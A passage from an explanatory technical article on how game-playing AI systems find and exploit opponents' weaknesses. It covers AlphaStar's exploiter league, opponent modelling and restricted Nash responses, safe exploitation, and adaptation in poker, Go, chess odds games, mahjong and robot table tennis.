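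AlphaStar then trained in a league, a large group of current and past agents. DeepMind had used a simpler league for the January version. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three types of agent:

- **Main agents** try to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all past players in the league. The other 15% are against past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters. If there are none that cause trouble, these games become ordinary self-play.
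- **Main exploiters** look for weaknesses in the main agents. The league saves a copy of an exploiter when it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when its time runs out. The exploiter then starts again from the human-trained network.
- **League exploiters** look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. The league saves a copy once an exploiter beats all the others in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit. It then has a 25% chance of starting again.

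An exploiter can use a strategy that would be bad against most opponents. Starting again makes it more likely to find a different weakness. Its saved copies stay in the league, so main agents have to keep practising against them.

For KataGo and the early Dota bot, people had to recognise a weakness and choose examples of it. Exploiters automate that work, and the developers only decide how the exploiters search and when to save them.

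### Choosing opponents by win rate

If main agents chose past opponents at random, a newly discovered weakness might hardly affect their training. The league eventually contained almost 900 players, so one exploiter would appear in only about 0.1% of those games. AlphaStar instead used a rule called prioritised fictitious self-play. An agent A meets a past player B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

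The sum covers every possible opponent C, and the function f turns a win rate x into a weight. AlphaStar used f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ to concentrate on difficult opponents, where a larger p gives the hardest ones more of the weight. An opponent that A always beats gets a weight of 0. Main exploiters and struggling main agents could use f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about their own strength.

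Here is how the two rules would divide an agent's games between three opponents, with p = 2:

| A's win rate against the opponent | Equal choice | Difficult opponents | Similar opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The effect is much larger in a big league. Suppose a main agent beats 899 past players 95% of the time but beats one exploiter only 20% of the time. With p = 2, it would play about 22% of these games against that exploiter. This share would fall as the agent learned to win, but the exploiter would remain available if the agent later forgot how to beat it.

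### What the league improved

To find out which parts of the league mattered, Vinyals and colleagues trained versions with different parts removed. They used one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and a shorter training run. These are the main agents' ratings on the team's internal Elo scale:

| Training method | Elo |
|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 |
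| Main agents and both types of exploiter | 1,824 |

The exploiters clearly helped, but the test may have favoured agents that had trained against similar opponents, because the test opponents included early league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training run.

The researchers also varied how main agents chose opponents when there were no exploiters. Playing half the games by ordinary self-play and half by the win-rate rule gave the rating of 1,540. Self-play alone reached 1,519, but those agents were more likely to forget how to beat their earlier versions, which games against past opponents helped prevent. The win-rate rule alone reached 1,273 and choosing evenly among all past players reached 1,143, so ordinary self-play contributed most to the agents' strength.

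Human data mattered even more than exploiters, and without it AlphaStar's rating fell to 149. The league could find weaknesses only in strategies that its agents could play, and human games supplied many of those strategies.

Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against 17 strategies that they had kept out of the league, such as an early attack with flying units. The main agents did better against these as training continued, which suggests that they were not improving only against the exploiters they had met. Even so, the league contained about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each agent beat the next at least 70% of the time, though only about 200 of these involved main agents alone. The developers wanted this pattern, since exploiters could help make the main agents more reliable even if they had serious weaknesses of their own.

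### AlphaStar's final rating

After 44 days of league training, DeepMind tested the final agents anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. These ratings placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the highest league.

But AlphaStar's final test was poorly suited to finding a weakness. Each final agent played only 30 games, and its opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues note that the results do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people played it repeatedly. They had stopped an earlier test after players identified its account, and they used several accounts in the final test partly to prevent this from happening again.

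Unlike the December 2018 agents, the final version also used a single network for each race, so a player who found a weakness could have tried it again on the same network. MaNa said he could still spot some weaknesses in the new version, but DeepMind did not report a match in which he tried to use them. The league probably made AlphaStar harder to exploit than ordinary self-play would have. It is unknown whether MaNa's old manoeuvre still worked, though he could have tested it in a few dozen games against the Protoss agent.

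### Later leagues

Training good exploiters takes a lot of computation, which became a problem for teams with fewer computers than DeepMind. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to reproduce AlphaStar's league for another StarCraft II program. Giving each exploiter as many training steps as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to keep up with the main agent, and the gap grew as training continued. An exploiter that always loses reveals little about the main agent's weaknesses, so a league can contain all three types of agent and still leave serious flaws in the main agent. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) addresses this problem with an exploiter that needs less training data.

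*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* lists Huang and colleagues among those who have improved AlphaStar's league. Their StarCraft II program, ROA-Star, assigns each exploiter a particular strategy instead of leaving it to find one by trial and error. This made the search for weaknesses more varied and helped the team train a strong program with far less computation than AlphaStar needed. ROA-Star's agents also learn to estimate the opponent's strategy during a game, so they can adapt to that opponent without changing their weights.

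## Opponent modelling and its risks

ROA-Star's estimate of its opponent's strategy is an opponent model. A program with a good model can win more from a weak opponent than it would with equilibrium play, but it can also lose more if the estimate is wrong or the opponent has deliberately misled it.

An opponent model may describe a particular player, using that player's record, such as how often a poker opponent has raised. It may describe a type of player, such as amateurs of a certain rank, and the program must then work out which type it is facing. Or it may describe players in general, assuming everyone has the same habits. A program with a general model gives every opponent the same reply in the same position, so it does not adapt to the player it faces.

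### Building a model from moves

The simplest model counts moves. The earlier rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time. A program could start with one imaginary observation of each move, a kind of starting estimate that statisticians call a Dirichlet prior, and then add the real observations. After 10 rocks, 5 papers and 5 scissors, it would put the chance of rock at 11 in 23, or 48%. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains that if the opponent's strategy never changes, the estimate approaches the true probabilities as the rounds add up.

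Modelling an opponent by counting their past choices is much harder in poker, because the program often can't see which cards the opponent held. If a player raises and everyone folds, the raise could have been a bluff or a very strong hand. The hands that players reveal are a biased sample, since a successful bluff rarely gets as far as showing the cards. According to *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, existing methods fail to accurately model even an opponent whose strategy never changes in some small two-player games.

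A program can learn faster if it has a list of possible types. Suppose it expects either the rock-heavy player or a scissors-heavy one, who plays scissors half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each. Bayes' rule gives

P(type | moves) ∝ P(type) × P(moves | type)

The rock-heavy player is twice as likely as the other type to play rock, so each rock doubles the odds in favour of that player. Each scissors halves them, and paper leaves them unchanged. Starting from equal odds, the same 20 rounds give odds of 2⁵, or 32 to 1, a probability of 97%.

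This method can fail if the real opponent is not on the list. For example, an opponent who always plays paper would leave the odds at 1 to 1 forever. The program would predict rock and scissors 37.5% of the time each and paper 25%. Its best reply to that prediction is rock, so it would lose every round.

In chess and Go, most positions never recur, so an opponent model has to generalise from similar ones. Developers can train a neural network on human games to do this. KataGo's developers released one in July 2024 that predicts the moves of players of different ranks and historical periods. Weakening an ordinary program is easier but gives a poor model of a human. Maia Chess, a project that builds human-like chess programs, tested versions of Stockfish that looked only a few moves ahead. These versions matched human moves only about 35–40% of the time, and even the shallowest predicted the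 moves of players rated 1,900 better than those of players rated 1,100.

### What a model can earn

Always playing paper earns 0.25 a round on average against the rock-heavy opponent but has an exploitability of 1. Playing all three moves equally often earns 0 on average and has an exploitability of 0.

The program can compromise by playing paper with probability q and the even mixture otherwise. On average, this gains 0.25q points a round against the rock-heavy opponent and loses q points a round against one who always plays scissors. With q = 0.4, the program gains 0.1 or loses 0.4. Whatever the value of q, the possible loss is four times the expected gain. If the opponent must be one of these two, the compromise gains points on average only when the chance of facing the rock-heavy opponent is above 80%.

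### Faking a habit

An opponent could also just pretend to favour rock. They play the rock-heavy mixture for n rounds while the program answers with paper, and on average they lose n/4 more rounds than they win. Then they switch to scissors and win every round until the program reacts. They come out ahead if that takes more than n/4 rounds. Tuomas Sandholm, who co-created Libratus, calls this the problem of getting taught and exploited.

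With n = 100, the opponent gives up about 25 points during the first stage. How much they win back depends on the model:

- **Counting moves:** The record contains about 50 rocks, 25 papers and 25 scissors. After 13 more scissors, rock has a better record than paper, so the program switches to rock. The opponent has won back only 13 points.
- **Two types, starting from equal odds:** The odds reach about 2²⁵ to 1 in favour of the rock-heavy type, and each scissors halves them. The program switches to rock once they fall below 2 to 1, which takes about 25 rounds. The opponent roughly breaks even.
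- **Two types, starting at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the rock-heavy type:** The program takes about 35 rounds to react, and the opponent gains about 10 points overall.

Strong initial confidence therefore makes a program easier to deceive. Counting moves looks safe in this example only because the opponent keeps playing scissors. An opponent who knows the counting rule can calculate the program's next move, except when two replies are tied, and beat it repeatedly.

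A program could react faster by using only the last 20 rounds, but it would detect habits that do not exist. A player who picks each move at random with equal probability will play rock at least 10 times in 20 rounds about 9% of the time.

The compromise strategy reduces the amount at stake but doesn't change the condition for a successful deception. The opponent loses 0.25q a round while faking the habit and gains q a round after switching, so they still need the program to take more than n/4 rounds to react.

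### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced a better compromise, the restricted Nash response. It finds an equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play anything. The program has no information about which of these opponents it is facing, so its strategy has to do reasonably well against both. Developers set p according to how far they trust the model.

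For the rock-heavy opponent, the calculation is short. Let r, s and t be the probabilities with which the program plays rock, paper and scissors. It earns 0.25(s − t) a round against the model. Its exploitability e is the largest of s − r, r − t and t − s, which are the average winnings of an opponent who always plays scissors, paper and rock. The program maximises

p × 0.25(s − t) − (1 − p) × e

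For a small e, the best choice is r = 1/3, s = 1/3 + e and t = 1/3 − e, which earns 0.5e. That is twice what the simple compromise earns at the same exploitability. Once e reaches 1/3, the program no longer plays scissors at all, and any further gain costs much more. The solution therefore jumps between three strategies:

| Value of p | Strategy | Average against the rock-heavy opponent | Exploitability |
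|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Even mixture | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | One-third rock, two-thirds paper | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The simple compromise with q = 1/3 is as exploitable as the middle strategy but earns only 0.083, because it still plays scissors, which loses to the opponent's favourite move.

The middle strategy is also harder to exploit with a faked habit. The opponent loses 1/6 of a point a round while faking it and gains 1/3 of a point a round after switching to scissors. They gain overall only if the program takes more than n/2 rounds to react, twice as long as before.

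Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player Texas hold'em. Their strategies were substantially more robust than best responses to the opponent model but still exploited suspected tendencies. They also built a program that chose among several such strategies during play, and it did much better than one that chose among ordinary best responses.

### When exploitation can be completely safe

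A restricted Nash response limits the possible loss but does not remove it. Safe exploitation has a stricter aim. Jeary and Turrini (2023) define it in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm worked out when a player can exploit an opponent with complete safety in a repeated game. The opponent has to make what they call a gift, a mistake that loses to equilibrium play. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move averages 0 against the even mixture. Exploiting an opponent who plays rock too often is therefore never completely safe, however obvious the habit is.

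Suppose the players could also show an empty hand, which loses to rock, paper and scissors. If the opponent did this once, a program playing the even mixture would gain a point more than the value of the game. It could then play paper for one round, or play the compromise strategy with q = 0.1 for ten rounds, and still average at least 0 over the whole match. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule keeps track of how much the program can afford to risk:

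kₜ₊₁ = kₜ + u(πₜ, aₜ) − v

Here kₜ is the amount available in round t, starting at 0, and v is the value of the game. The term u(πₜ, aₜ) is what the program's strategy πₜ earns on average against the opponent's actual move aₜ. In every round, the program must choose a strategy whose exploitability is at most kₜ.

The rule uses the average because a program can win a round by luck, without any gift from its opponent. Suppose a program plays the even mixture in the first round and, if it wins, risks that point by playing paper in the second. It wins the first round a third of the time, and an opponent who knows its plan then plays scissors, so the program loses an average of a third of a point over the two rounds.

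Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their methods on Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. Calling a bet with the lowest card is a gift to the opponent, since that card can never win. The safe methods that took the most risk earned significantly more than methods that only chose among equilibrium strategies. Against strong opponents who changed their play, every safe method did better than an unrestricted best response.

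These guarantees depend on the program having an exact equilibrium strategy. Jeary and Turrini point out that programs for no-limit hold'em have to simplify the game to calculate an approximate one. Such a program may already be losing money to a good opponent without detecting it, so an apparent gift may not leave it with anything to risk.

### Pluribus

Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Sandholm built after Libratus, played six-player no-limit Texas hold'em without modelling its particular opponents or adapting its strategy to their habits. In 2019 it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against professionals, five at a time, and won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand.

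In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm gave two reasons for not modelling opponents. The first, which also applied to Libratus, was that a program that tried to exploit its opponents could be exploited in return. The second was that existing modelling methods needed far too many hands to match human ability, except in small games.

The second problem is that a match can be too short to reveal a professional's habits reliably. Suppose a sound player would raise 20% of the time in some situation, one professional raises 25% of the time, and the situation comes up once in 50 hands. A program would need about 256 examples for that five-point difference to be twice its standard error. Collecting them would take 12,800 hands, more than the whole match, and the professional could change the habit at any time.

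Opponents can't mislead a program with a fixed strategy by faking a habit, but they can still study it for weaknesses. Pluribus also had no equilibrium guarantee, because that applies only to two-player games. Its match is evidence that a fixed strategy can work well in practice against several strong humans.

Pluribus allowed for different styles of play in general, but did not estimate which style a particular player preferred. Its search looked a limited distance ahead and then let each player continue in one of four ways: with the normal strategy, or with one of three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. Its plan therefore had to work even if the other players changed style.

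### Exploiting opponents through search

Since then, researchers have tried to add opponent models to search. One advantage is speed, because a search only has to solve the part of the game that lies ahead, while the original restricted Nash response has to solve the whole game again whenever the model changes. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (2022) introduced a search that can be set anywhere between cautious play and a best response to the model, with a proven upper limit on its exploitability.

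Large poker programs are exploitable even before they adapt to an opponent. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore replaces the usual standard with "adaptation safety", which requires only that using an opponent model does not make the program more exploitable than it would be without one. This is a more realistic target for no-limit hold'em, but a program could meet it and still have a serious weakness.

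A search with limited depth can also miss an opponent's later mistakes, because it usually evaluates the positions at its limit as though both sides will play perfectly from there. If an opponent plays the early betting rounds well but calls too often at the end, the search can't find that weakness until the late calls fall within its depth limit.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) replaces the single value at the search's depth limit with a table. Each row is a strategy the program could follow from there, each column is one the opponent could follow, and the entries give the results. When the program has a model of the opponent, it replaces the opponent's options with the modelled strategy. It can then steer towards positions where that opponent will make mistakes later. In tests on poker and Battleship, this more than doubled the winnings against opponents whose mistakes came after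 the depth limit. The method builds on the restricted Nash response, so it limits losses when the model is wrong.

It is still hard to decide how far to trust a model as evidence accumulates. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) proposes restricted responses whose strength is scheduled according to confidence. In the rock-paper-scissors example, p might start below 2/3 and rise as the habit continued. This would keep the program from acting on a few early moves, but a patient opponent could still fake the habit until p was high.

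### KataGo in handicap games

KataGo has a built-in model of a type of opponent, one weaker or stronger than itself. This model matters mainly in handicap games, where a program that assumes perfect replies will evaluate its position as losing and may not search for moves that a weaker player would find difficult.

Wu trained KataGo for games between unequal players by giving one side up to eight times as much search as the other in some self-play games. The side with more search started at a disadvantage, and an extra input gave the network the difference in search. Posting as lightvector in *KataGo new run*, Wu explained that the stronger side learned to make the game messy while the weaker side learned to keep it solid. The new network also stopped invading all four corners at the start of handicap games, perhaps because this settled the position too early.

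Both sides in KataGo's training games used the same network, so if the stronger side found a trick that worked too well, the weaker side would learn to avoid it. This encouraged KataGo to learn general ways of using an advantage rather than tricks that work only on one opponent. It also meant that KataGo learned to beat a weaker version of itself, which may make quite different mistakes from a human. Wu thought that top amateurs and professionals would still be better than KataGo at giving weaker players handicaps of more than six stones. To build a very strong handicap program, he would start by modelling human play from online games.

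During a real game, KataGo has its network evaluate positions as though one side were stronger, without reducing the opponent's search. Its example configuration file lets users choose a value from −3, for a much stronger opponent, to 3, for a much weaker one. Each step represents a doubling of search, so 3 corresponds to the eight-to-one ratio. By default, KataGo sets the value itself from the handicap and the compensation points, with a cap of 0.045 for each point of the opponent's lead. For a lead of 18.5 points, like Shin Jin-seo's in 2026, the cap would be about 0.83, equivalent to 1.8 times as much search.

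The default settings would therefore have made KataGo play a little more aggressively against Shin unless somebody changed them. They would have had the same effect against an amateur with the same handicap, because KataGo's estimate of its opponent's strength depends only on the conditions of the game. The 2020 release notes, on KataGo's page headed *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*, suggest that users could probably get better results by adjusting the setting for a specific opponent and time limit, but then the operator would be adapting to the opponent, not KataGo.

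KataGo also has experimental logic for mirror Go, a trick in which a player copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. The developers anticipated this habit, so the program doesn't have to learn it during play.

### Leela Chess Zero without a piece

Leela Chess Zero provides much more evidence about how well this kind of model works against strong humans. Its developers run versions on the chess site Lichess that start without a knight, a rook or the queen, and these versions also use a fixed model of their opponent.

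The first version relied on a setting called contempt, similar in purpose to Deep Blue's table of that name. The user enters how much stronger Leela is than its opponent, and the search adjusts its estimates of winning, drawing and losing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) suggested entering a rating advantage of 250 points for games in which Leela starts without a knight. In March 2024, this version lost to the grandmaster David Navara, with two wins, two draws and six losses. It did much better against weaker players. According to the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, its performance rating in one month of games without the queenside knight was 2,818, against opponents with an average rating of 2,389.

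The developers then trained a network specifically for these handicaps. It learned from games between the earlier version and a program that imitated strong human play, according to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024). In December 2024, the new version beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, with six wins, seven draws and one loss. Two short matches against different people don't measure the improvement precisely, but the new network also did well against many other players.

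More search can weaken the versions of Leela that start without a knight or queen. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run them, explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that a deep search finds the opponent's best replies and rates every move as losing, so the program picks the move that would hold out longest against a perfect player. With a shallower search, it is more likely to try a trap that a human may miss. The team therefore limited the program to 20,000 positions per move when it plays without a knight and 800 when it plays without the queen.

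*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a way to search deeply without making the imagined opponent stronger. The search works normally at Leela's turns. At the opponent's turns, it works normally for a set number of visits, then freezes each reply's share of the visits. Suppose the limit is five visits, and a tempting capture gets three while a quiet defence gets two. The search will follow the capture 60% of the time from then on, even if later visits show that the capture loses. The attacker that beat KataGo used a similar idea when it picked KataGo's replies from the policy output.

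Joshi compared the two kinds of search in games without the queen against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search got worse beyond 800 positions, while the new method kept improving. The new method added about 150 rating points against humans online. Joshi also suggests using it in ordinary self-play, because it searches for positions where the network's initial evaluation is wrong. In one example, the network rated a badly losing position as even. Training on such positions might help to remove weaknesses, but Joshi did not train a new network to test this.

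### Results against strong players

Opponent modelling suits games at material odds because the program has little to lose. If perfect play would win for the side with the extra rook, the value of the game to Leela is already a loss. No trap can bring its result below that value, so every trap is safe in Ganzfried and Sandholm's sense. In an even game, the same traps could turn a draw into a defeat.

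In the fast games below, each player had about three minutes plus one or two seconds a move. Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) report the results of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players. The slow games come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

| Opponent | Leela's missing piece | Speed | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
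|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | Knight | Fast | 13, 2, 1 |
| Nakamura | Rook | Fast | 7, 5, 2 |
| World top-50 grandmasters | Rook | Fast | 39, 11, 9 |
| Club players to international masters | Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |

Leela's performance rating without a rook was 2,909 in the fast games against top grandmasters but 2,321 in the slow games. With more time, humans notice more of the traps, so a model based on fast play overestimates how often they will make mistakes in slow games.

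The developers met this problem in January 2025, during an eight-game match against Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who had helped train Deep Blue. Benjamin had an hour a game plus 30 seconds a move, and Leela started without a knight. The team had tuned the program against an imitation of a grandmaster playing faster games. After a poor first day, they raised the search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions because Benjamin would see more than the imitation did. Kaufman reports that Leela outscored Benjamin by one point over the remaining five games, but says this could have been luck. Another page of the same forum discussion says Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left.

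The fixed model also makes Leela too willing to draw with weak players. Kaufman explains that it assumes an opponent good enough to score 50%, so it often allows a draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. In July 2025, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2,082 posted three consecutive draws against the version that plays without a rook, which had just beaten Nakamura. In each game he closed the position with a similar wall of pawns and moved one piece back and forth between two squares, a knight in the first game and his king in the other two. One game lasted 125 moves. He may have left out other results, and a draw with an extra rook is a modest result. But Leela's model of its opponent did not change in response to his play, so it did not try harder to win, as it could safely have done against a weaker player.

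### Learning to beat a fixed model

Players can improve by practising against the program because it does not learn about them. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how one player found good opening lines by trial and error. *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024) describes the developers' plans to change the opening book, and perhaps the network, so that repeated openings would not become "a memory test".

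Persistence alone was often not enough. Kaufman mentions a strong grandmaster who played nearly forty fast games against the version without a knight before winning one.

A challenge in early 2026 shows what a very strong player could achieve with practice. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games against Leela, which gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, after which the organisers gave players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose international rating in fast chess was above 2,700, had a losing record on his first day but eventually won 20–14. He said his earlier practice in even faster games against the version without a queen had helped a lot.

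## Adapting from memory within a match

Jeffery Xiong could practise against Leela as much as he liked because the program kept nothing from one game to the next. An agent with memory could record what a player had done and choose its moves accordingly, even with fixed weights. It wouldn't need the separate opponent model described in the previous section, because the network itself would interpret the record.

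It is tempting to think that memory would have stopped Kellin Pelrine from beating the same KataGo bot in 14 games out of 15. That would have required three things:

- **Noticing:** The agent detects that this opponent is beating it in an unusual way.
- **A better reply:** The agent is able to play something that works against the trick.
- **Relevant training:** The agent met similar changes of fortune in training and learned to switch to the better reply.

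### How fixed weights can produce changing play

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its state, from one step to the next. At step t it computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is what the agent has just observed and hₜ is the new state. The function f, which contains the weights, is the same at every step. In rock-paper-scissors, three of the numbers in h could count the opponent's rocks, papers and scissors, and the network could play whatever beats the largest count. Its play would then change during a match although its weights did not.

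A transformer can keep the whole record of the match in its input, called the context, instead of compressing the past in this way. At each decision, the network combines the earlier entries that matter most, so it can use a particular move from an earlier game as long as the record still fits in the context.

*Transformers as Game Players* (2024) proves, by constructing the weights, that a transformer can exactly carry out V-learning, an existing learning algorithm for games. A network with fixed weights can therefore learn during a match just as a program running V-learning does. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training on a game as large as Go would find them.

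### Training over many opponents

To learn to use its memory, an agent needs training in which memory pays. One suitable objective is to choose the weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K], with the opponent drawn at random from a pool D

Here R₁ to R_K are the results of K rounds against the same opponent. The agent keeps its memory between rounds, but it starts each match without knowing which opponent it has drawn.

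Suppose the pool contains three rock-paper-scissors players, one who always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. An agent without memory averages 0 points per round whatever it does. An agent with memory also averages 0 in the first round, but it can use the opponent's first move to win every later round. It averages 9 points over ten rounds, so training strongly favours networks that use memory.

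In ordinary self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent. Once both play the even mixture, every reply scores 0 on average, so remembering the opponent's moves does not improve the agent's score. Developers also usually clear the memory after each game, so the agent cannot carry what it observed into the next one. Memory may still help within a game that has hidden information, such as StarCraft II, where the agent can record which enemy units a scout saw. But an agent can learn to do this without learning to recognise that an opponent has used the same trick three times.

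How well an agent adapts also depends on the pool of opponents it trains against. The agent in the example never trained against an opponent who changed habits, so it might keep playing paper against someone who had switched from rock to scissors.

### Wrestling robots

*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) tested several ways of adapting to an opponent that keeps improving. It introduced RoboSumo, a simulated contest between many-legged robots. A robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making the opponent's body touch the ground.

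They compared four kinds of agent:

- One did not adapt.
- One relied on memory. Its recurrent network also received its latest reward and a signal at the end of each bout, and it kept its state from one bout to the next.
- One continued ordinary training during the match, a method called tracking.
- One used meta-learning, in which training prepares the weights so that a few small updates during a match will be as useful as possible.

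In its simplest form, the meta-learning update is

φ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

where Lᵢ is the agent's loss against version i of the opponent, ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and α is the step size. Training chooses θ and α to make the new weights φ do well against version i + 1. The agent therefore learns to use bouts against today's opponent to prepare for tomorrow's. In the experiments it took three such steps at a time.

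The agents trained against a pool of opponents saved at different stages of self-play. In the test, they faced new opponents, each replaced by a later version of itself after every round. A round had only three bouts, while each new version of the opponent had trained on another 90. The meta-learning agents usually raised their win rates within about 100 bouts, while the other agents often did worse as the match went on. Tracking began to work when the agents had more than 50 bouts per round. Meta-learning gained almost nothing from the extra bouts, perhaps because it was limited to three steps.

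In a larger tournament, 105 agents played 1,000 matches of 100 rounds each. The meta-learning agents rated highest within each type of robot and network. Agents with recurrent networks generally did well, but the one designed to adapt through memory did no better than an ordinary recurrent network, and sometimes slightly worse.

The training gave the networks little chance to learn to use memory, which may explain the apparently poor result. The researchers reset the recurrent state whenever the opponent changed version, so the networks never practised carrying information from one version to the next. The opponents were also getting better at wrestling in general, rather than looking for a weakness in a particular agent. The agents were simulated robots, and nobody compared them with humans.

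### Suphx and its starting hand

Suphx, a Microsoft program for Japanese mahjong, was much stronger. In mahjong, four players draw and discard tiles, each trying to complete a winning hand. Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) report in *Suphx* that the program played 5,760 games on the site Tenhou and reached a long-term rating of 8.74 dan, compared with 7.46 for a group of top human players.

The researchers also developed a method for adjusting Suphx's weights at the start of each round:

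1. Keep Suphx's own tiles fixed and deal the remaining tiles at random.
2. Let four copies of Suphx play out the round, and repeat this 100,000 times with different deals.
3. Use the results to update the weights for this hand.
4. Play the real round with the new weights, then restore the old ones.

In one example, Suphx was in last place in the final round and needed more than 12,000 points to move up. The original program chose a discard that made a small win likely. The updated program chose one that made a win less likely but large enough to move up, and it escaped last place.

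The adjusted program had a win rate of 66% against the unadjusted one in tests on hundreds of starting hands. But the update uses no information about the opponents, because all the simulated players are copies of Suphx. A reckless opponent and a timid one would lead to the same adjustment, apart from randomness in the simulations. Suphx also restores its old weights after each round, so it could not learn from a trick that had just beaten it. Li and colleagues suggest repeating the simulations after each discard, which would account for more of the visible tiles but still not for a player's habits.

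The adjustment also took too long for Tenhou's time limits, so Suphx did not use it there and reached its rating of 8.74 dan with fixed weights.

### Transformers that infer an opponent

Since 2024, researchers have trained transformers specifically to exploit opponents they have not met before. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes one method. The researchers generate many different opponents, use reinforcement learning to find good play against each, and train a single transformer on the records of those games, arranged as a curriculum. The transformer learns to play any role in the game and to adjust to an unknown opponent from the moves in its context. This closely follows the objective above, with the generated opponents as the pool D.

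*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trained a transformer for Leduc poker in two stages. The model first learned to identify its opponent's habits while playing an equilibrium strategy, so wrong guesses did not affect its play. It then learned to exploit those habits. Its input included how often the opponent had taken certain actions in five kinds of situation.

The test used six styles of opponent at two strengths each, with exploitability ranging from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds per hand. StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy, and up to 0.821 more against very exploitable opponents, while remaining nearly as hard to exploit as that strategy. This is good evidence that a network can detect an opponent's habit and find a profitable reply. But Leduc poker has only six cards, and recognising exploitation by a clever opponent is harder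 than exploiting a weak one.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) applies the idea to an agent based on AlphaHoldem, a strong poker program. A small transformer processes the history of several hands, and the agent trains in a league of its best earlier versions. These opponents vary more than those in plain self-play, so remembering how one plays can help. However, they all come from the same training, which may leave out the odd strategies that a human would try.

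A transformer's predictions can also guide a search. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), a sequence model plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers first trained it on records of 200,000 100-round matches between randomly generated players. During play, the model uses the record so far to simulate both players' moves over the next 15 rounds, then shifts towards the actions that turned out well in simulation.

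Language models can do something similar without special training. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) gives a ready-made model the transcripts of earlier negotiations and tells it to play the opponent. The agent can then test offers on this imitation before making a real one. The imitation reflects the opponent's average behaviour over the whole record. The paper argues that the agent can still adapt to a changing opponent, but it may be slow, because after 100 rounds of one behaviour, ten rounds of another make up only 9% of the record.

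None of these experiments tested a superhuman agent against a person who had found a weakness in it.

### Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot

Table tennis provides a more direct test, because people played several games against a robot that adjusted to them, and the players then described what they had tried. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) reports 29 matches between Google DeepMind's robot and people it had never played. The robot won 13. It beat every beginner, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players and lost to everyone more advanced.

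The robot had 17 separate skills, such as a fast forehand aimed to the left, each stored in a small network with fixed weights. A controller chose one skill whenever the opponent hit the ball. For this it kept a table of preferences, which it updated after each shot according to whether the ball had landed on the opponent's side. During a rally, hand-written rules produced a shortlist, and the controller chose skill i from it with probability

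p(i) = exp(Hᵢ + Rᵢ) / Σ exp(Hⱼ + Rⱼ)

Hᵢ is the preference for the skill, Rᵢ is the skill's expected success rate against this kind of ball, and the sum covers the shortlist. If two skills are equally weighted, the controller chooses each half the time. If the preference for one falls by 1, its share drops to 27%. The preferences carried over between games against the same person, so the robot passes the same-position test.

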